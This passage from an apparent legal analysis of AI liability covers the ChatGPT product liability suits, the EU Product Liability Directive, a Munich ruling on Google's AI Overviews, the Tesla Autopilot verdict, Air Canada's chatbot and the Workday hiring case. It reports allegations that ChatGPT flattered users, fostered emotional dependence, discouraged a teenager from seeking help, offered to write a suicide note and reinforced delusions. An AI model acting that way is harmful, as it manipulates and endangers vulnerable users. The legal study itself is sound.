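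The First Amendment does not protect all speech. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the law professor Mary Anne Franks points out that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. An opponent of the suits argues in the same article that people should be able to create works without fearing liability for what a tiny fraction of the audience does. That worry is serious for a novelist, who cannot know who is reading, but weaker for a company whose chatbot writes each answer for one person, using what that person has just written.

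### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The largest group of American suits concerns OpenAI's ChatGPT. Judge Stephen Murphy brought together twelve suits from across California as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, JCCP 5431 (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 3 February 2026). One judge can then manage the evidence and legal arguments for all twelve, though they can still be tried separately.

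Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs had filed a motion in November 2025 to coordinate eight suits. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, counts five wrongful-death claims among the eight, two of them over the deaths of minors. The plaintiffs in the other three suits allege that ChatGPT caused delusions.

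The plaintiffs claim strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. They also claim unfair business practices and, where someone died, wrongful death. They allege that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to make users emotionally dependent by having it store intimate details, act like a human, flatter users, prompt them to keep talking, and be constantly available. All eight suits concern GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to that model because it flattered users, but the update cannot explain every case, since Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died on 11 April, two weeks before its release.

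Adam's parents filed the first of these suits in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking help and offered to write a suicide note. In its first answer, in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes OpenAI's statement that Adam had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used ChatGPT. According to Particle's *OpenAI Denies Liability in Teen Suicide Lawsuit, Citing Misuse of ChatGPT*, OpenAI also said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to contact crisis services or trusted adults. OpenAI relied on its terms of use, which limit its liability, and on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for information that others provide.

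Section 230 can protect a company from liability for information provided by someone else, so it is hard to combine with the argument that a chatbot's output is the company's own protected speech. If ChatGPT's sentences are OpenAI's expression, nobody else provided them, and treating them as someone else's information weakens OpenAI's claim that they are its own speech. A defendant can still rely on users' right to receive the output, as Character Technologies did, rather than on its own right to speak.

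The terms of use are also a limited defence, because the injured person may never have accepted them. In one of the twelve suits, First County Bank represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her and then himself. The bank alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusions.

The cases have moved slowly. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. Murphy's order paused all the suits until a trial judge was appointed, which may explain why the Raines, whose suit was the oldest, objected. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in early August Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. By then the suits had been pending for seven months to a year, and no jury had heard any of them.

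### Whether the user's act breaks the chain of causation

OpenAI's main defence in the Raine case is that the user caused the harm. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the company citing "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The company's rules forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and bar minors from using it without a parent's consent.

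This defence has some support in law. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's wrong and the death, unless the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or caused the mental state that led to it. The plaintiffs' allegations about dependence and delusions are meant to meet the second exception, and the defendants can counter them with their evidence of earlier illness. In four of the eight suits, the plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI broke a Californian law against deliberately aiding suicide. That will be difficult to prove if no person at OpenAI knew about the conversations.

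Misuse normally excuses a manufacturer only if it was unforeseeable. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals suggests that a safeguard worked, and a jury might conclude that OpenAI had done what it could. But the referrals would also show that the software kept detecting a danger while the conversations continued, so OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable.

The defence is stronger when another person commits a crime. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. In Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The defence is weaker when a user follows the product's advice. If a product answers medical questions, asking it one and believing the answer is hardly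 misuse. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's claim that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

The nurse's click probably would not break the chain of causation in the triage case either, because the firm expected nurses to accept the assistant's proposals, and experiments show that people often accept wrong ones. Her mistake might still affect how much each party pays.

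### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, software is a product even if a company supplies it only through the cloud, but information is not. In 2021, under the older rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The directive does not settle whether a chatbot that gives the same advice is defective software or merely a source of bad information, so a court will eventually have to decide. Defective software seems the more likely answer, because the program produces the advice when it runs.

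Besides the medical-software firm and the maker of any defective component, the woman could sue a company that put its own name on the assistant or substantially modified it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there, a company that stores and ships the product can be liable instead. If she cannot identify any responsible company in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it does neither within a month.

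Open-source developers who supply software outside any commercial activity are exempt. If the firm built the assistant on a model from such developers, the firm would be liable for defects in the model as well as in its own work, and the woman could not sue the model's developers.

Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the firm to disclose evidence, such as its test results on unusual heart attacks, its complaints file, and the log for that evening. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The preamble to the European Union's law adds that a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling what it has, since a patient could do little with a million lines of raw logs.

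The directive also lists situations in which a court must presume part of the claim, although the defendant may rebut each presumption.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect |
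| The product is defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of harm | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

If the law required a product to keep logs, the preamble treats missing logs as a breach of a safety rule, so a firm cannot benefit from failing to keep them.

The last presumption matters most for AI. The woman would have to show only that the assistant was likely to be defective, without explaining how it works or even why its complexity makes her case difficult. That helps in countries whose courts normally require a high degree of probability. It may add little in Ireland, where civil courts already require only that a claim be more probable than not. She would still need some evidence about the assistant's general performance, because a single wrong urgency level is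 not an obvious malfunction.

Several defences in the ChatGPT cases would be weaker under the directive. A company cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. Injured people can recover compensation for medically recognised psychological injury, which would cover some of the delusions the Californian plaintiffs describe. But the court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

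Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if a defect in the agent injures someone. The directive excludes purely financial losses, such as those from a bad investment the agent makes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers with any losses from its AI agent, and the directive would not change that.

The directive exempts a component's maker from liability if the defect results from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The creator of a general-purpose model would probably use this exemption against a firm that had adapted the model badly. Member states may remove the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Covington (2025), a law firm that tracks the national laws, reports in an August 2026 update that Finland's draft does not allow this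 defence, while Germany, the Netherlands and seven other states are keeping it. Two people with the same injury from the same AI product could therefore get different results in Finland and Germany.

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so by August. Twelve other states had drafts, and the three furthest along, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands, expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The delays matter because an individual generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains it, though judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far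 as they can.

The older rules still apply to products that reached the market before the changeover on 9 December. If the hospital's assistant went on sale in 2025, the woman could not use the new presumptions unless someone has substantially modified it since. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the older European rules, and it is unclear whether software supplied on its own counts as a product. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, began a review in 2025.

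### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who sue in negligence. Companies would still have been liable only if they were at fault, but courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool because of her ethnicity could have used these rules, whereas the Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination alone.

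The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules in a European Parliament debate in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger and wanted the rules to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

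The AI Act will impose many duties, as Kokalari says, but it gives an injured person no right to compensation. The Product Liability Directive already covers an AI product that injures someone the way a charger might, which weakens Van Sparrentak's comparison. The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive mainly affects people with other kinds of harm, who must rely on national negligence laws and ordinary rules of evidence.

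### A German court and Google's AI summaries

Defamation is another kind of harm. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled that Google is directly responsible for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The summaries had linked two German publishing companies to subscription scams. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) notes that the first source Google cited did not mention the publishers.

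German courts had long held search engines liable for other people's pages only after someone notified the search engine of an obvious violation. The Munich court declined to extend that rule to Google's summaries, because they used their own words and structure and contained accusations that none of the linked pages made. The publishers could not have sued the writers of those pages over accusations the pages did not contain, so without a claim against Google they would have had no adequate remedy. This part of the reasoning addresses the problem of many hands, because the court held that a statement still has a responsible author when software assembles it.

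Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the links. The court replied that a casual reader may take a self-contained answer at face value, and that the summaries gave no sign that they might be unreliable. It added that a summary would not be very useful if readers had to verify every link.

In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation suit against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT's answer to a journalist had falsely described Walters as accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can make errors and partly on the fact that the journalist had not believed the accusation.

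The Munich ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. It is a preliminary injunction that forbids Google to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and it awards no damages. The publishers had complained to Google in early February and still found a similar summary eight days later, so the court did not need to decide whether Google is liable before anyone complains. Security Management reports that Google announced an appeal.

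Other German courts are moving in the same direction. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists related rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, which rest on different statutes. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, whose decision would carry much more weight than the Munich injunction.

### Strict liability and the fear of deterring useful products

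In theory, negligence and strict liability give a company the same reason to adopt a worthwhile safeguard. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm it causes, so it will spend $3 million to avoid $5 million of expected harm. It will spend the same under negligence, where it pays only if it was careless, provided that courts judge carelessness accurately. Courts often cannot do this with AI, because the probabilities are uncertain and the company holds the evidence. Strict liability does not require them to judge carelessness, which is probably the best practical argument for it.

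The two rules also differ in who bears the remaining risk. After the first safeguard in the earlier example, there is still a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million harm, an expected loss of $5 million a year. Under negligence, the victims bear this loss if the company was careful. Full strict liability makes the company pay, so it will withdraw a product that earns only $4 million a year.

Whether that is a good result depends on benefits the company doesn't collect. If customers value the product at $10 million a year more than they pay, withdrawing it destroys $14 million of value to prevent $5 million of harm. If they value it at only $500,000 more than they pay, society is better off without it. The objection that strict liability deters useful products is therefore strongest for those such as medical software, which may save many patients without earning the company anything extra.

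There is historical evidence for the objection. In the 1980s, a wave of lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine drove two of its three American makers out of the market. In 1986, Congress created a fund that compensates injured children without requiring proof of fault and limits suits against the makers. The law professor Eric Goldman fears something similar for chatbots, and suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that plaintiffs' lawyers could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

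The chatbot companies have so far changed their products rather than abandoned them. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for minors in November 2025. Politicians and regulators were also pressing both companies at the time, so the lawsuits may not be the only reason for the changes. European legislators even expected the new directive to encourage the use of AI by making the law more predictable.

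The two sides are also closer than their labels suggest, because product liability stops well short of making a company pay for all harm. If nurses alone would miss 40 unusual heart attacks a year and the assistant misses 20, full strict liability would make the firm pay for the 20 it missed and give it no credit for the 20 it caught. Under the directive, the firm pays only if the assistant is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and a court could find that it is safe enough. The woman would then receive no compensation, as she might in a negligence suit.

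Neither rule works well when the possible harm exceeds what the company can pay. A company with $100 million in assets can lose no more than that, even if it causes $500 million of harm. Lowering the yearly chance of that harm from 2% to 1% is therefore worth only $1 million to the company, so it has no financial reason to buy the $3 million safeguard.

The case for full strict liability is strongest when AI agents harm outsiders. Triage software is at least meant to help patients, but Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, could not have made it safer, and stood to gain nothing from it. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care in using agents cannot eliminate the danger to third parties. Stanciuc reports that even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has raised the idea of a liability scheme for companies whose models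 can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

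## Dividing liability between developer, deployer and user

An injured person who proves that an AI product was defective may still collect only part of her loss from its maker, because a driver, an employer or a hospital has usually contributed to the harm too. Juries assign each party a percentage of the liability afterwards, but companies try to settle the division in advance through contracts and insurance.

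### The Autopilot verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

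In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee. The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that $19.5 million of this was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, bringing the total to about $243 million. Tesla therefore owes nearly twice the victims' total losses, although the jury assigned it only a third of the fault.

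The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked adequate warnings and three safety features: software to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, argues for blaming the driver. The driver, McGee, was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and the Chamber says the plaintiffs identified no car on sale in 2019 that would have prevented the crash. It also argues that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop unnecessarily and be hit from behind. According to the Chamber,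 nobody would have demanded these features in a car without Autopilot, so the verdict gives carmakers a reason to leave driver assistance out.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a driver who has to steer cannot search the floor for long. Tesla had also been warned about the problem. After an earlier fatal crash in Florida, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended in 2017 that Tesla and other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The Chamber's point about the accelerator is harder to answer and probably helps explain why the jury put two-thirds of the fault on McGee.

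The punitive damages look more vulnerable on appeal than the finding of fault. Florida law generally limits them to three times the compensation. Bloom applied that limit to the full $129 million in compensation, which allows up to $387 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce would apply it only to Tesla's $42.57 million share, which allows up to $127.71 million and would cut the total award to about $170 million. The Chamber points out that under Bloom's method, a defendant with 1% of the fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation and up to $3 million in punitive damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending.

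Tesla has settled other such cases before a jury could divide the fault. The Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a confidential settlement in September over a Model S that hit a fire engine in California while Autopilot was on.

### When one party cannot pay

Florida abolished joint and several liability for most negligence cases in 2006, so Tesla owes compensation only for its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have collected all $129 million from Tesla, which would then have had to seek McGee's $86.43 million share from him. Both rules lead to the same result if McGee can pay. If he had only $1 million, the victims could collect $43.57 million under Florida's rule and the full $129 million under joint and several liability, leaving aside punitive damages and the settlement he actually made.

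| | Payment by share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's final cost | $42.57 million | $128 million |
| McGee's final cost | $1 million | $1 million |
| Loss left with the victims | $85.43 million | Nothing |

If each party pays only its own share, people who were standing beside a parked car bear two-thirds of the loss. Under joint and several liability, a company with a third of the fault pays 99% of the compensation. In the real case, McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. They keep whatever he paid them, and nobody owes them the rest of his share.

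Some American states use compromise rules. In California, each negligent defendant is liable for all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost pay, but only for its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. Other states divide a share that cannot be collected among everyone else at fault, including an injured person who was partly at fault.

Suppose the woman whose heart attack the triage assistant missed has lost $1 million. A jury puts 50% of the fault on the medical-software firm, 40% on the hospital and 10% on her, because she left out a symptom. The firm is bankrupt. If each party is liable only for its own share, the hospital pays her $400,000. Under joint and several liability, the hospital pays $900,000. If the law divides the firm's $500,000 share between the hospital and the woman in proportion to their fault, four to one, the hospital pays $800,000.

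The European Union's new product liability directive uses joint and several liability, and a third party's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a court applied the directive to the Key Largo crash and found the car defective, Tesla would have to compensate the victims in full and then try to recover part of the money from McGee. The directive also lets a manufacturer agree not to recover money from a small software company whose component it uses. A start-up that supplies one module of the triage assistant could therefore avoid bankruptcy over a single claim if the medical-software firm agreed to this.

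### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts can more easily decide who is responsible when a company deploys an AI system to speak to its own customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not accept claims after travel, as another page of the site explained, and it refused to refund the difference.

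In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, to a customer misled by its chatbot. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

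The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was modest. The tribunal did not have to decide what any supplier of the chatbot owed, because Moffatt had sued only the airline. The result still makes sense for a customer, who can see the airline's name on the screen but cannot tell whose model produced the answer. If a supplier was at fault, Air Canada could try to recover the money under their contract.

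### A hiring-software vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, rather than the employers that use its software to handle job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. His suit, filed in 2023, alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

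American employment law mainly restrains employers, and Workday is not the employer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), written by Judge Rita Lin, let the case go ahead on the ground that the federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. An outside company can be an agent if employers have delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that they had. It would be harder to treat a company as an agent if its software merely applied an employer's own criteria by rote.

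Lin tested the argument with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know this, so they haven't intended to discriminate, and if the vendor were not liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin solved this version of the problem of many hands by looking at who performed the function. Her ruling does not release the employers, since they cannot avoid liability by handing hiring to someone else. She dismissed the claim that Workday itself intended to discriminate but left the disparate impact claim, which alleges that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

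A June 2026 ruling went further under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct under that law, so Workday's liability need not depend on that of its customers. The ruling also allowed claims by people outside California, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state.

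In May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the classes on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

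Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. Workday therefore argues that a court would have to decide job by job whether it acted as an agent. It also argues that, for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that the features ever scored them.

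Workday also notes that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is less convincing, because rejection or silence would be the usual result with or without a biased tool. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. A useful comparison would need success rates for each group of applicants, with the features on and off.

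The plaintiffs may struggle to make that comparison. Workday says their expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not include it. Workday knows most about whether its tools are biased, but Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in June 2026 a judge let it withhold its own bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege.

### How contracts move the cost

A contract between two companies usually cannot reduce what either owes to an injured outsider, but it can determine which of them ultimately bears the cost. The most important terms are liability caps, which limit what one company can recover from the other; indemnities, which oblige one to cover the other's losses; and usage rules, which define what the customer may do with the model.

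At the start of 2026, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic limited liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Both companies promised to defend customers against claims that the model's output infringed copyright or other intellectual property, but made no similar promise about bodily injury or discrimination. OpenAI's terms also required customers to indemnify it for claims arising from the applications they built.

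Suppose the medical-software firm pays a model's creator $200,000 a year, and a court orders the firm to pay the woman $1 million. Under such a cap, the firm could recover only about $200,000 from the creator, even if a flaw in the model caused all the harm. If she sued the creator instead, the creator might ask the firm to cover the claim. Either way, most of the loss falls on the firm, which may be much smaller than the creator and less able to find the flaw.

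A developer's usage rules can strengthen its position in a liability dispute. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes medical or employment decisions without human review. This is a reasonable safety rule, but it also lets the developer argue that the customer broke the contract if the review was poor. A nurse's ninety-second check, for example, may not count as meaningful review. The customer then takes the blame for the system's failure, in a commercial equivalent of the moral crumple zone.

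Large customers can negotiate better terms. After the Mobley ruling, a lawyer at Duane Morris advised employers on the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire* to review their vendors' warranties and indemnities and their own rights to audit the tools. The right to audit may be the most valuable, because an indemnity pays only after harm has occurred and only if the vendor still has money. An employer that can test the tool could switch off a biased feature before it rejects anyone.

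### Insurance

Insurers have started to treat AI as a separate risk. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI losses, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. A hospital that renews an ordinary liability policy may therefore lose coverage for harm caused by its triage software.

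Insurers worry more about many claims at once than about one large claim. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose all the hospitals use the same model, which has a 1% chance a year of failing everywhere at once. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but it comes as a $1 billion bill about once a century. The insurer would have to hold far more capital to sell the same cover.

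Insurers have begun to offer specialist policies to fill the gap. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover from Lloyd's of London insurers for losses caused by underperforming AI products. The policy covers a drop from a product's earlier performance, so it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. It would not necessarily pay for a single wrong answer from a chatbot that was performing as expected, which may be what Moffatt received. Such policies could also improve safety, because a maker has a financial reason to fix faults if the insurer tests the product before setting the premium.

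The insurance available to the largest developers is small compared with their possible losses. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. A verdict as large as the one against Tesla would use up most of the $300 million.

British law uses insurance to separate who pays the victim from who finally bears the cost. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the motor insurer must compensate the people injured, including the person in the driver's seat, without their having to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. The rule will matter only once Britain authorises vehicles to drive themselves,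 and it would not cover Autopilot, which needs an attentive driver.

The insurer still has to prove that the manufacturer was at fault or that there was a defect, but it is much better placed to do so than a bereaved family because it employs engineers and may have files on dozens of similar crashes. If it fails, it bears the cost and eventually passes it on to everyone who pays premiums. An owner who fails to install a safety-critical update can lose some of the insurance protection.

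A similar scheme for the triage assistant would be harder to design. A self-driving car that hits somebody has plainly caused an accident, but a wrongly low urgency level is harder to recognize because most patients given a low level can wait. A hospital's insurer would first need a way to establish that the level was wrong and that the delay made the patient worse.

### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply

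People who favor holding the developer liable cite its control over the product, its knowledge of it and its ability to pay. Tesla chose where Autopilot would work, and Workday has the results of its own bias tests. A large company can also spread a loss across its customers. Tesla delivered about 367,500 cars in 2019, so its $42.57 million in compensatory damages comes to about $116 per car.

Ability to pay is the weakest of these reasons, because it has no bearing on who could have avoided the harm. Assigning liability on that basis also makes careful drivers pay more for their cars because of reckless ones. Those who would hold others liable emphasise that the deployer chose how to use the product and that the user misbehaved. The Chamber argues that nobody would have died in Key Largo if McGee had been watching the road. If the creator pays for everything, its customers may also have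 little reason to be careful.

One way to decide between these arguments is to place the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, a principle the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and the others don't have to pay for more expensive ones.

Under this principle, the medical-software firm should bear the loss from the triage assistant's weakness with jaw pain. Suppose the firm could correct the weakness by buying more records for $300,000, while each of its 50 customers could have a second nurse check such patients for $40,000 a year. The hospitals would together spend $2 million a year on a problem that the firm could solve once. But the hospital should bear the loss from hurried checking at ninety seconds per patient, because the firm cannot hire nurses for it. If the underlying model behaves differently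 after an unannounced update, the model's creator could have prevented the harm most cheaply by giving notice.

In hiring, the vendor can often detect bias that its customers can't. If a tool accepts 20% of one group and 16% of another, an employer would need about 1,450 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few small employers get that many, while Workday's customers together receive hundreds of millions of applications a year. But the vendor would need to know applicants' ages or races to run the test, and many employers avoid sharing them. An employer that sets an odd requirement of its own, such as no gaps in employment, is best placed to know whether the job needs it.

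Benavides is harder because the answer depends on whether we consider a single crash or all of them. McGee could have prevented this crash at no cost by leaving his phone on the floor. But some drivers will always look away, and the threat of death has not stopped them, so the threat of a lawsuit probably won't either. Suppose a camera that monitors the driver costs $200 a car, or $20 million for 100,000 cars. If the cameras prevent $4 million of harm a year for ten years, they save $40 million, and only the carmaker can build them into every car.

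Payment by share can discourage such a precaution. A carmaker that expects to pay 33% of the compensation would save only about $13 million by fitting the cameras, so it has no financial reason to spend $20 million on them, even though they would save $40 million in total. Drivers would save the rest but cannot redesign the car. Punitive damages can make up the difference, but only crudely, because a jury chooses the amount after one terrible crash without estimating what the cameras would have saved in all the others.

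Like the Hand formula, the principle needs figures that courts often lack, so a judge might pick the party that looks, in hindsight, most able to have prevented the harm. Some errors can't be prevented at reasonable cost. For example, a patient's heart attack may resemble a stomach upset so closely that no reasonable test would have exposed the product's fault and no nurse would have noticed it. Making the firm or the hospital pay would then do little to prevent similar errors, so the reason to do it would be that either can insure against the loss more easily than the patient can.

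## How authorities and courts enforce the duties

Public authorities can act against a company before its product has hurt anyone. But most of their powers over AI are new, and the penalties vary widely.

### Why damages alone may not be enough

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell examined when society should rely on lawsuits and when on safety rules. Lawsuits work well if the company understands its risks better than regulators do, and they cost little when nothing goes wrong. They work badly if the company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or if the victims are unlikely to sue.

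Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the firm can lose no more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $1 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $25 million of expected harm a year but save the firm only $500,000. If the safeguard cost $5 million a year, a firm that considered only its own money would not adopt it.

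An authority could change this calculation by fining the firm for omitting the safeguard, without waiting for a disaster. The safeguard costs the firm $4.5 million more than it saves. If the authority had only a one-in-four chance of discovering the omission, the fine would have to exceed $18 million to make the safeguard worth buying.

Other harm is spread too thinly for individual lawsuits. If a faulty billing agent overcharges two million customers by $15 each, the total is $30 million, but nobody hires a lawyer over $15. Customers can sometimes sue as a group, though many companies' terms require each customer to go through private arbitration separately. Some victims never learn they have a claim, such as an applicant whom biased hiring software rejected before anyone read her form.

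Shavell concluded that lawsuits and regulation should usually work together, because regulators can also make mistakes, such as requiring the wrong safeguard when they know less than the developer. Lawsuits could do much to control the risks of the triage assistant, since a patient whose heart attack went undetected knows that she was hurt, and the medical-software firm or its insurer can probably pay. They could do much less to control the risk that a frontier model might help someone shut down a power grid.

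### From a request for documents to a criminal charge

An authority usually begins by demanding information. In September 2025, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. If the authority finds a breach, it can seek a fine, but a fine does not itself change the product. A corrective order does require a change, such as a new age check. A recall takes the product out of use, though for software it often means only a compulsory patch. Criminal charges are the most severe tool and require the strongest proof.

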